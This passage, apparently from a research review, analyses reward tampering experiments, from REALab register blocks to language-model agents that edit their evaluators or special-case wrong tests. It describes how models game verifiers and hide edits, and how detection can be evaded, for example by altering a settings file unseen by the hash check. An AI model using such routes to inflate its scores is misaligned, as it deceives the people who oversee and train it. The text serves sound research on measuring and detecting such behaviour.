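These rates look better than those in Unlock Door, but the approval scores came from a different kind of source, an approver that Uesato and colleagues had trained to avoid tampering by penalising it for differences between the written and read rewards. Its scores discouraged moving the blocks, so an approval agent that simply followed them would leave the blocks alone, whether or not its learning algorithm would otherwise have given it an incentive to tamper.

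The results therefore provide little evidence about decoupling. Approval QL's rate was 2 points lower than DA-QL's, but that difference is within the variation between seeds. Uesato and colleagues attribute the approval agents' low rates to the approver, and add that its scores may have removed the incentive to tamper or just made tampering harder to discover. The standard agent still tampered in 68% of episodes, so agents could clearly gain from moving the blocks in this task.

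The penalty was there because, without it, approvers in Seek-Avoid "tamper often", and so did the agents that learned from their scores. An approver trained only on directly delivered rewards gains nothing by corrupting a register, so these were presumably accidents on the way to the objects. Uesato and colleagues don't give a rate, but their result means that frequent corruption can happen in practice without an incentive. A 6% baseline from Unlock Door would not indicate the accident rate in Seek-Avoid.

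### How a shifted block misleads an imitator

Random actions often left a register with the same error for a whole episode. This persistent error was mostly noise for the approval agents but a much more serious problem for imitation learners.

An imitation learner copies a demonstrator, here an agent that already knew the task. Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds. In *offline imitation*, the demonstrator chooses every action during training and the learner only has to predict its choices. In *DAgger*, the learner chooses 90% of the actions and the demonstrator's choices serve as corrections, so the learner gets practice in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

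DAgger and offline imitation both had a return of 14.0 when they received the demonstrator's choices directly. When the choices passed through a register, DAgger's return fell to roughly half of that and offline imitation's to about a quarter. Uesato and colleagues think this was largely because the register stored each action as a number.

Suppose turning left is action 3 and throwing an object is action 5. If someone has knocked the base block out of place by 2, every demonstration of turning left looks like throwing. Action numbers are only labels, so a small error can be as harmful as a large one. An approval learner with the same register would read every score as 2 too high but still choose correctly.

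The discrepancy metric gives the same result in both cases. An error of 2 is below the threshold of 10, so neither episode would count as tampering, whereas an error of 12 would count as tampering in both.

The failure of offline imitation also shows a problem with using low returns as supporting evidence of tampering. The learner didn't choose any actions during training, so its training could not have rewarded it for moving a block. Yet its feedback was corrupt and its return was low, which would look like tampering in a reward learner. DAgger is a less clear case because the learner's own actions can disturb the demonstrations it learns from. Uesato and colleagues left that case to future work.

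A different encoding might prevent most of the damage. For example, the experimenter could write a known number before each demonstration and subtract the resulting error from the next reading. This would correct for a displaced base block, but not for a knock to the offset block between the two readings. The experimenter would also learn how far the base block had moved.

### Interference with a meter

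An agent can also corrupt the information that the feedback provider relies on. In *REALab*, that information can come from a score meter with its own register. If the agent disturbs the meter, the provider writes the wrong value and the feedback register delivers that value unchanged. This is *hidden interference*, meaning real interference with feedback that the metric does not detect. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls manipulating a reward function's inputs "input tampering".

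The full error in what the learner reads has two parts:

$$\tilde D - D^{*} = (\tilde D - D) + (D - D^{*})$$

Here $D^{*}$ is the value the provider would have written with a correct meter. The discrepancy metric measures only the first bracketed term. In this made-up example, the agent has just collected a small apple worth 1, and each disturbance changes a value by 12.

| What the agent disturbs | Value with a correct meter | Written value | Read value | Discrepancy |
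|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feedback register | 1 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Score meter | 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 1 | 13 | 1 | −12 |

The metric does not detect the disturbed meter in the third row. In the fourth row, it shows a large discrepancy even though the learner reads the correct value.

The approval experiments had a similar weakness because the agent's query reached the feedback function through a *query register*, which was also a physical object. If an agent disturbed this register, the feedback function could score a different action from the one the learner had queried. The written and read scores would still match, but the learner would assign the score to the wrong action.

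To detect either problem, an experimenter could log the actual score and query inside the simulator and compare them with what reached the provider. The true return can also help because the simulator calculates it without the meter. An agent that inflates its score instead of collecting apples would have high readings and a low true return. The true return might not reveal an agent that disturbs the meter on its way to the apples, much as tampering hardly reduced Approval PG's return.

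*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how much damage can occur without any discrepancy. It first tested the reset action described earlier on gridworld agents rewarded for relieving simulated needs. The reset changes the reward function's input, so the function correctly calculates a reward for relief that the agent did not earn by doing the task. If that reward passed through a register, the written and read values would be equal.

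In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the reset action and 2 of 80 succeeded with it. In a second task, 20 of 20 runs succeeded without the action and 0 of 20 succeeded with it. Metoyer proved that relief could earn an agent at most 0.75 per episode, and found solutions that earned more on every layout in a sample of 200. Giving up on the task was therefore not the best way to earn reward, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better solutions.

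Counting how often agents pressed the reset would have been misleading. All 80 runs with the reset action met the criterion for repeated tampering of more than five presses per episode. But these episodes lasted more than 600 steps, and an agent that acts at random presses about 91 times in 640 steps. In one setting, the trained agents pressed on 6.1% of steps, compared with 14.3% for random behaviour. Metoyer concludes that the repeated-tampering labels mostly reflect episode length. Comparing agents with and without the reset is more informative, and a register experiment could make a similar comparison by fixing the blocks or meters in place for some agents.

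### Where the blocks stand

Approval agents in Unlock Door tampered only when they met a register along the way, so their measured tampering rates depend heavily on where the registers are, even if the learning algorithm stays the same. If the blocks were next to the sensor that opens the door, every successful agent would have to pass them, and Approval PG's rate could be far above 18%. If the blocks were in a distant corner, its rate might fall to zero.

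Reporting corruption per encounter as well as per episode would help for these agents. Suppose Approval PG and DA-PG each met a register in 900 of their 5,000 episodes. Approval PG's 18% rate would mean that it corrupted its feedback in all 900, and DA-PG's 6% rate would mean that it did so in 300. Their rates per encounter would then be 100% and 33%, which would depend less on how often the agents happened to meet a register.

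This would be less suitable for a standard reward learner, since finding the blocks is part of what it learns. It also has to discover the blocks during training, which is why Kumar and colleagues adjusted the distance between the blocks and the apples. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent design *can* learn to tamper, but the resulting percentage does not estimate how often it would tamper elsewhere. Measuring each agent with the blocks at several distances would distinguish an agent that seeks them out from one that uses them only when they are nearby.

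Distance also protects the register less when a single action can accomplish more. Uesato and colleagues expect real applications of approval learning to use high-level actions, such as an instruction to a separate controller. One such instruction could start a long series of movements that ends at the register, so even an agent that looks only one action ahead might gain from giving it.

### Later work

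Nobody appears to have published a replication of the REALab experiments. The platform runs on an internal DeepMind simulator, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the percentages or run more seeds. The results therefore rest on one group's training runs, mostly two per agent. Some later work builds on the theory instead. For example, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reinterprets decoupled approval as one of several ways to change the training environment so that the agent has no incentive to control its reward mechanism.

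The closest later experiment, in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses a camera instead of a register. In its gridworld, Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole for points.

Their method, MONA, trains the agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, so training does not optimize for future reward. Agents trained this way pushed in one box as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. Similarly, approval agents in Unlock Door did not take extra steps to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that MONA cannot prevent exploits that take only one step. Throwing a block already within reach is arguably such an exploit, which would explain why Approval PG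 still had a rate of 18%.

Camera Dropbox does not test the discrepancy metric. Blocking the camera affects what the reward mechanism can detect, but the points for each box still arrive unchanged, so the metric would be zero no matter how often the agent cheated. The researchers therefore identified cheating from the agent's behaviour.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the original contrast from the released data, without repeating the full training runs. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's own pilot runs replaced the perfect approval signal with a learned one and used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The best of these agents never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath points out that an agent that fails at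 everything has no opportunity to cheat. A register experiment with a tampering rate of zero would therefore also need to check whether the agent had learned to do anything.

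## Training experiments with reward errors of known size

In REALab, the size of an error depends on how far a block happened to move. In other experiments, researchers choose the error, add it to the reward and observe what the agent learns, so they can compare the size of an error directly with its effect.

### Tabular tests of decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues split a fixed amount of corruption at random among the states of each of 1,000 random environments, then trained agents in them. DA-PG succeeded in all of the environments and Approval PG in 35%.

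Approval PG often succeeded even though it had an incentive to seek out corruption and there was plenty to find. A likely reason is that only differences in corruption affect the choice between actions. Each action could lead to many different states, so the average corruption may often have been similar across actions. If the averages for two actions are 40 and 41, corruption shifts the comparison between them by only 1.

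Their two-action example keeps the corruption fixed and varies the learner. Approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and taking the bad action adds 10 to the reading. DA-QL learned the good action in 98% of runs, DA-QL without its correction in 15%, and Approval QL in none. Approval QL fails because it reads 10 after the bad action and 1 after the good one. The uncorrected learner's failures are harder to explain, because at any given moment it gets higher readings for the good action:

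| What the agent mostly does | Average reading for a query about the good action | Average reading for a query about the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bad action | about 11 | about 10 |
| Takes the good action | about 1 | about 0 |

Suppose the agent starts by taking the bad action. Most of its queries are also about the bad action, so the estimate for that action settles near 10. The few queries about the good action slowly pull its estimate toward 11. Once that estimate passes 10, the agent switches to the good action, and the corruption stops. Most queries are now about the good action and return about 1, so its estimate falls quickly. The estimate for the bad action stays near 10 because the agent now rarely asks about it. The agent soon switches back, and the cycle repeats. Uesato and colleagues saw this pattern in their plots, where the good action's estimate climbed steadily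 and then suddenly dropped.

This is the confounding described earlier. With the correction, both estimates fall together when the corruption stops, so the good action stays ahead.

The discrepancy would separate successful runs from failed ones in this example, since it is 10 after the bad action and zero after the good one. (A threshold of 10 would miss it, because the discrepancy never exceeds 10.)

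### Finding corrupt states from abrupt changes

All of these comparisons require the written values. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues tried to find corrupt states from the read values alone. Everitt and colleagues had proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Mancuso and colleagues assumed that the true reward changes gradually and that corruption causes abrupt jumps.

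Formally, the experimenter supplies a distance $d(x,y)$ between states, and the true reward $R$ must satisfy

$$|R(x) - R(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

for every pair of states. The algorithm looks for pairs of read values that break this rule. It sorts the states by how badly they break it, removes the worst offenders one at a time, and stops when the next state no longer conflicts with any that remain. It then replaces each removed reading with the lowest value that the rule allows, given the clean states.

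The first test, Corners, is a five-by-five grid. The goal in the top left corner is worth 10, and rewards fall to 6 along the two far edges. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. With distance measured in steps, the observed reward in each of these corners conflicts with eight clean cells, while no clean cell conflicts with more than two others, so the algorithm finds both corners. An ordinary learner went straight to one of them and stayed there, for an observed total of 73 and a true total of 48. The learner with the algorithm reached the best true total, 64, but needed 57,000 episodes, compared with 31,410 for a learner that received the true rewards.

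The second grid, OnTheWay, has two more corrupt cells near the goal. Mancuso and colleagues write that the optimal policy must enter corrupt cells in this grid, which would take the algorithm beyond the conditions of their proof. Their results table appears to contradict this, because the observed and true totals are both 64. The totals should differ if the agent entered a cell whose observed reward is too high.

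Adding up the rewards in the grid resolves most of the conflict. The reported totals fit episodes of eight moves.

| Route | True total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonally to the goal, through one corrupt cell | 64 | 67 |
| Best route that avoids every corrupt cell | 61 | 61 |
| Straight to a corrupt corner, then staying there | 48 | 73 |
| Reported for the algorithm | 64 | 64 |

The claim in the text is therefore right, and no agent could have reached 64 without entering a corrupt cell. The observed total should have been 67. One possible explanation is that the table lists rewards after the algorithm's repairs, since the repaired value of that cell is 8 and gives exactly 64. (The calculation uses the paper's rule for true rewards, under which the cell is worth 8. The drawing of the grid says 6, which would lower the best true total to 62 and break the assumption of gradual change.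 The best route would still pass through the corrupt cell.)

An optimal agent in this grid thus has a discrepancy of 3 in every episode, simply because the corrupt cell is on its way.

The method would also flag a legitimate reward that changes abruptly. Suppose an apple worth 10 lies in a five-by-five grid where every other cell is worth 0. The apple's cell conflicts with all 24 others, so the algorithm removes it and replaces the 10 with −1. The agent would then learn to avoid the apple. Sparse rewards, such as a single point for winning a chess game, can cause the same problem. The experimenter could allow for the apple by multiplying all distances by 10, but the algorithm would then also accept the false readings of 11 in Corners.

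Gradual corruption, by contrast, may never produce a jump large enough to notice. A base block that drifts by 0.02 a step could reach an error of 10 without one.

### Judging a reward by what it would teach

Another substitute for the written value is a prediction. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, first train a model to predict rewards, using experience that contains no reward hacking. They then check each new experience as follows:

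1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, the learner stores the experience and continues.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains both for thousands of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs the two resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and value estimates.
4. The learner keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

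The first step is essentially a discrepancy metric that uses the predicted reward instead of the written value. The later steps check whether a discrepancy would cause harm.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a version that discarded every experience with a large discrepancy. It failed to reach the best performance because it also discarded useful experience. This is direct evidence that spurious detections can reduce performance when a training method acts on them.

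The clearest example is Box Moving, where the agent should move a box up by stepping on arrows in a small grid. Two versions contain the same reward error, an unexpected +5 in one cell. In the first, the cell is at the bottom, and the ordinary learner kept returning to it, which moved the box down. In the second, the cell is at the top, where collecting the +5 doesn't interfere with the task. The full method rejected the harmful experiences in the first version, accepted all experiences in the second, and learned the intended behaviour in both.

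Reacher is a more ambiguous case. A robot arm has 50 steps to reach a target whose position changes each episode. It loses reward for distance from the target and for effort, so its ordinary rewards are never positive. Opryshko and colleagues added a bonus of 50 for keeping the tip of the arm in a small, fixed region for 15 consecutive steps. They intended this to represent a robot holding down a button to tamper with its reward.

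The target sometimes lies inside this region. An arm that reaches the target by step 35 and stays there will then collect the bonus just by doing its task. Even an agent trained only on the true reward should therefore collect the bonus in roughly the share of episodes that put the target in the region. A tampering rate for Reacher would have to be compared with that baseline, which the paper doesn't give. An agent that has learned to exploit the bonus can collect it wherever the target is.

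The exploit also starts in these innocent episodes, because the ordinary learner consistently discovered the bonus when a target fell inside the region, and then learned to go there at other times. The method of Opryshko and colleagues rejected such experiences. The arm was doing its task in those episodes, so counting them as tampering would be a mistake, but learning from them would still have created an incentive to tamper.

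In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a much larger bonus left the ordinary learner with a lower return than an agent that never received the bonus. The bonus was ten times the contact force and applied only when the force exceeded 400 and the robot was moving fast, so it was worth at least 4,000 in a single step. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing high contact forces is too brittle to produce a stable policy.

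Across seven tasks, with ten runs each, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It depends heavily on the quality of its scores. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, because it compares two scores that can each be off by $\epsilon$. The scores can be unreliable when the environment changes. In one task, adding more supervisors to the scene didn't change the rules, but it made the reward predictions less accurate and detection less consistent. The checks also made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in the robot tasks.

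### How language models learn from right and wrong answers

Researchers often train language models on maths and programming problems with a *verifier*, a program or another language model that gives each answer a reward of 1 if it seems correct and 0 if it doesn't. In most of the experiments below, researchers start with a reliable verdict and sometimes flip it, so the reliable verdict is the written value and the possibly flipped one is the read value. When the verifier itself makes a mistake, however, the written value is already wrong, so measuring the verifier's errors requires a second, more reliable verdict.

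Many of these experiments use *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Adding 50 to all eight rewards doesn't change these values. If all eight rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that problem.

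### Random errors

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so $J$ is 0.7. The reward contains no information about correctness when $J$ is zero, and it favours wrong answers when $J$ is negative.

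El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the final accuracy of two small models trained with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
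| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

For each model, more errors meant lower accuracy, but the same error rates can affect models very differently. On MATH, a harder benchmark, a $J$ of 0.3 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy only from 52.8% to 52.6%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 52.2% to 24.9%.

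Random reward errors make training settle closer to the original model in these experiments, which included a penalty for moving away from it. The errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty. Without the penalty, they might be expected only to slow learning, since the average update still points in the right direction. El Mansouri and colleagues show that with standard GRPO, how much the signal weakens also depends on how hard the problem is. At the error rates in the example above, the signal shrinks to about 70% of its normal strength if half the answers are correct, and to about 56% if only a tenth are.

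Their correction estimates the two error rates and uses them to rescale the rewards. In the variant without the standard deviation, it divides each $A_i$ by $J$, which restores the balance between reward and penalty. The correction raised accuracy for both models at every error rate in the table. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with a $J$ of 0.7, compared with 65.7% without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. The original balance may instead have weighted the penalty too heavily for this model.

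Errors can also be random but clustered. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained two models to write short programs, each checked by three unit tests. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table shows the final reward on other problems, scored without errors.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 | 0.884 |
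| All results for all answers to a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all answers to a problem | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for a single answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that flipped the rewards for a whole group of answers did less damage than errors that flipped them separately. Flipping every reward for a problem exactly reverses the comparison between its answers, so at a 10% error rate the model still gets the right comparison for 90% of problems. Separate errors affect many more groups. If only one of eight answers is correct and each reward has a 10% chance of flipping, at least one wrong answer is rewarded in about 52% of groups.

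Several rows are based on only one or two training runs, so small differences mean little. The best evidence is for Qwen3 8B with whole-group flips. It lost less than 1 percentage point at the tested rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%, although the data at 20% are also compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by rejecting correct answers in an unusual format. Error rates then become a less reliable guide. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained models with two existing reward models as judges:

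| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ | Accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | 0.59 | 70.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 22% | 32% | 0.46 | 72.6% | 64.0% |

AceMath is the better judge by these rates, but both models learned less from it. One reason may be that the researchers measured the rates partly on correct answers with altered numbers, rather than on the models' own mistakes.

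The most harmful errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in training without verifier errors. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

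Similar failures happen without planted errors. In one study in the review, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a typical reasoning phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Plesner and colleagues may have seen a milder version. They trained Qwen3 8B using two language models as judges, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With the larger judge, the final reward was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from running the tests. With the smaller judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and they did not establish that the model had learned to exploit particular mistakes by the judge.

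Some errors depend on the answer but do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests accepted some incorrect programs. The training reward was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on other problems barely changed. Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case, because a model can't influence which keys are wrong. Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

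### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards can raise a model's maths score, although they should teach it nothing about maths. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

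Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a limit on how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, and that this model's habit of reasoning in code helps with maths.

A reply attributes the result to the benchmark instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of them before. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another study argues that the effect of clipping is too weak to explain the result, and that stronger models benefit from random rewards even outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

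So a rising score is weak evidence that the reward was accurate. Testing several model families on problems written after the models were trained would rule out at least some of these explanations.

### What the size of an error predicts

Error rates are a useful guide when the errors are random and everything else stays the same, as in the GSM8K table, but a poor one for comparing different kinds of error. In one reviewed study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 by only about 4 points, from 75.9% to 72.0%. The "python" error lowered accuracy by 85 points. A threshold on the size of the discrepancy could not separate these cases, because when rewards are either 0 or 1, every error has a size of 1.

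In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the damage from planted triggers depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it at the start. A harmful error can look negligible before training because the discrepancy rate is close to zero when very few answers contain the trigger. The rate rises only as the model learns to use the trigger.

A change in the discrepancy rate during training may therefore be more informative than its initial level. In the study with incomplete unit tests, false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps, which fits the lack of harm. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which a weak judge graded medical answers against specific criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

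A rising rate can still be a false signal. In Reacher, an arm that gets better at holding its position will collect the bonus more often when the target lies inside the bonus region, even if it enters the region only to reach the target. Comparison with an agent trained on the true reward would show how much of the increase comes from skill alone.

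## Experiments with language model agents that can edit their own scoring

Language model agents often work in a folder of files, where they write code, run it and read the results. If the program that calculates their score is in the same folder, the agents can edit it, much as a REALab agent can move the blocks that hold its feedback. To measure this, researchers compare the score reported in the folder, which takes the place of the read value, with a separately calculated trusted score, which takes the place of the written value.

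The analogy fails in two ways. First, a value written to the register should be read back unchanged, but the trusted and reported scores come from separate calculations, which can disagree even if nobody interferes with either. Second, the language model is fixed in most of these experiments, so no learning algorithm reinforces the edits, and there is no tampering incentive in the sense used so far. An agent may still edit the scoring program because its instructions ask for a high score or because the program looks broken, and the gap between the scores can be the same in both cases.

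### Three tasks and four levels of access

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the REALab experiments. Its agents worked on three machine learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, recognising objects in small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In each task, the agent edited code that trained a classifier, and a program called the evaluator then reported how well the classifier did on test data. The agents ran on either TinyLlama (about 1 billion parameters) or a version of Qwen (7 billion). Both are far weaker than current models.

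An agent could cheat by editing the evaluator or by letting the training code read the test data. Four access regimes differed in which of these routes they allowed. When a regime locked the evaluator, the experimenters calculated the score with an untouched copy outside the folder. A scripted attacker tried both routes, and a control agent changed nothing.

| Regime | Can evaluator edits change the score? | Can training read the test data? | Scripted attacks that worked | Control episodes with disagreeing scores (TinyLlama, Qwen) |
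|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | yes | yes | both | 7 of 120, 4 of 120 |
| evalhashlock | no | yes | reading test data | 0, 0 |
| train_deny | yes | no | editing the evaluator | 0, 0 |
| full_locked | no | no | neither | 0, 0 |

Each attack worked in all 120 episodes per model or in none of them, so blocking one route did nothing to close the other.

### Disagreement without an edit

If any disagreement counted as tampering, the control agent would be falsely flagged at rates of 5.8% and 3.3% in the mutable regime, close to the 6% rate of the REALab agent that received its rewards directly.

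The cause of the disagreements is unclear. Atinafu and Cohen mention wrong labels in test sets and small differences between copies of a dataset. Wrong labels seem an unlikely cause, since they should affect both scores equally. The scores also never disagreed under train_deny, which is odd because the evaluator was just as editable there. If disagreements were independent and equally likely in the two regimes, all 11 would fall in the same regime only about one time in a thousand.

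Atinafu and Cohen labelled these 11 episodes inconclusive because their rule requires evidence beyond disagreement before an episode counts as compromised. That evidence can be a change in the evaluator's *hash* (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does) or a log entry showing that the training code read the test data. Under this rule, the control agent had no false positives in any regime.

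A control in which the agent edits nothing is a weak test of the rule, since the hash cannot change. In a harder control, the agent would edit the evaluator for an innocent reason, such as fixing a bug or printing more decimal places.

The rule can also miss tampering. If an agent altered a settings file that the evaluator reads, the evaluator's own hash would stay the same and the episode would count as inconclusive. Atinafu and Cohen leave checks on such files to future work.

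In other cases, the hash can reveal interference that comparing the scores would miss. The folder also contains a copy of the program that calculates the trusted score, and Atinafu and Cohen describe using an untouched outside copy only in the locked regimes. In the other two regimes, an agent might be able to edit both programs so that they report the same false score. The scores would then agree, but the evaluator's hash would have changed.

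### Why a locked evaluator gives zero disagreement

In the locked regimes, the experimenters replace the reported score with the trusted one. Suppose a classifier is right 71% of the time and the agent edits the evaluator to report 99%. If the evaluator is editable, the reported and trusted scores differ by 28 percentage points. In a locked regime, the experimenters discard the 99% and record 71% as both scores, so the difference is zero whatever the agent did.

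The zeros in the locked rows of the table therefore don't measure anything. Atinafu and Cohen write in their abstract that locking eliminates tampering attempts, but replacing the score only guarantees that any attempts fail.

Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing to record the register that their non-embedded agent did not use. Atinafu and Cohen could do the same by running the edited evaluator and logging its output without using it for scoring. They already record the hash, which shows whether the agent edited the file.

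### Edits in half of the episodes

Atinafu and Cohen also tested two "natural" agents, which were asked to improve the score but not prompted to cheat. These agents tried to edit the evaluator in 50% of their episodes. The logs show no attempts to read test data during training, although the logging can miss reads by processes that the training code starts.

The 50% figure combines the two agents, each of which ran 120 episodes per model and regime. Atinafu and Cohen don't report the agents' rates separately. The combined rate would be 50% if one agent always edited the evaluator and the other never did, but also if each edited it half the time. The first possibility seems more likely, because the rate appears to be the same for both language models despite their difference in size. That would make sense if it depended on how the experimenters had set up each agent.

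Any edit to the evaluator's main file counts as an attempt, even if the agent only proposes it, so correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would count. Many of the edits must have done more than that, since Atinafu and Cohen report that scores rose substantially above the trusted ones when the evaluator was editable. But they don't report what share of the edits raised the score. Even an edit that raised the score could result from a misunderstanding, because a weak model asked for a higher number may fail to infer that the evaluator is off limits.

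### The dispute over benign edits

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), led to an argument about this problem. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access to what they presented as its own training code, including a file that calculated its reward, but never trained it in this last setting.

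The model tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also altered a test that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

In a forum discussion of *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a critic who had read the samples objected that many were benign. The user had asked how many training episodes had run so far. The folder didn't contain that information, but it did contain a reward function that returned −10 for everything. The model often remarked that this looked broken, changed it so that "the agent could learn", and told the user what it had done. Some of the 7 most serious cases were like this. In one, the model planned to keep returning −10 for the test's single input so that the test would still pass, and to calculate sensible rewards for all other inputs.

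Another commenter classified 25 of the 48 trials in which the reward had risen to a nonzero value. The motive seemed malign in 14 of them, and in 6 the model was fairly clearly malign and also did not reveal the edit. If the same proportions held for the 45 reported cases, about 25 would have a malign motive and about 11 would be malign and undisclosed.

The critic accepted that the count was correct if tampering meant only editing the reward file, but objected that words like "tampering" and "hack" imply something worse. One of the researchers replied that the edits were objectionable even with good intentions, because the user had only asked for a number. The researchers also argued that the benign explanations might be excuses. Earlier training had included a reward from a *preference model*, which scores how helpful, honest and harmless an answer seems, and a plausible excuse might have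 received a higher score. The commenter who had done the tally was sceptical at first, but found the idea more likely after looking at some examples.

The researchers agreed that they had cut too much of this from the paper. They published all 7 cases and said that in several, the model was honestly trying to do the task and edited the reward out of confusion. They added that similar explanations had appeared in a version of the training without a preference model, so the preference model could not be the whole reason for them. They still thought the main result held.

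Even 11 cases in 32,768 trials would be far more than the helpful-only model's none in 100,000, so the earlier training did have an effect, but it is harder to tell what that effect was. The model may have learned to pursue reward, or it may have learned that editing files is an acceptable response to an awkward task. Both would raise the number of edits above the baseline.

The critic also pointed out that a function that always returns −10 could hardly have been the one training the model. Editing it would then not change what the model learned, which makes the function an example of irrelevant feedback.

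### Cheating that leaves the tests alone

The dispute concerned file changes made without bad intent. Stronger models can also cheat without changing any file used for scoring. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks with a deliberately wrong test, so no correct program could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks, every time by adding a special case to its program that returned the wrong answer the test required. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed fewer than 3% of theirs.

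None of the cheating runs left an edited test. Comparing the reported result with a fresh run of the same tests would also have shown no difference, because the programs did pass. In register terms, this is gaming, and the discrepancy is zero. Ghosh could identify the cheating only because every pass on an impossible task is a cheat by design.

The table compares two ways of detecting reward tampering. The first applies fixed rules to a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. The rules look for signs such as edited tests, attempts to use the network, and values copied from the tests into the program. The second asks a language model to read the record.

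| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
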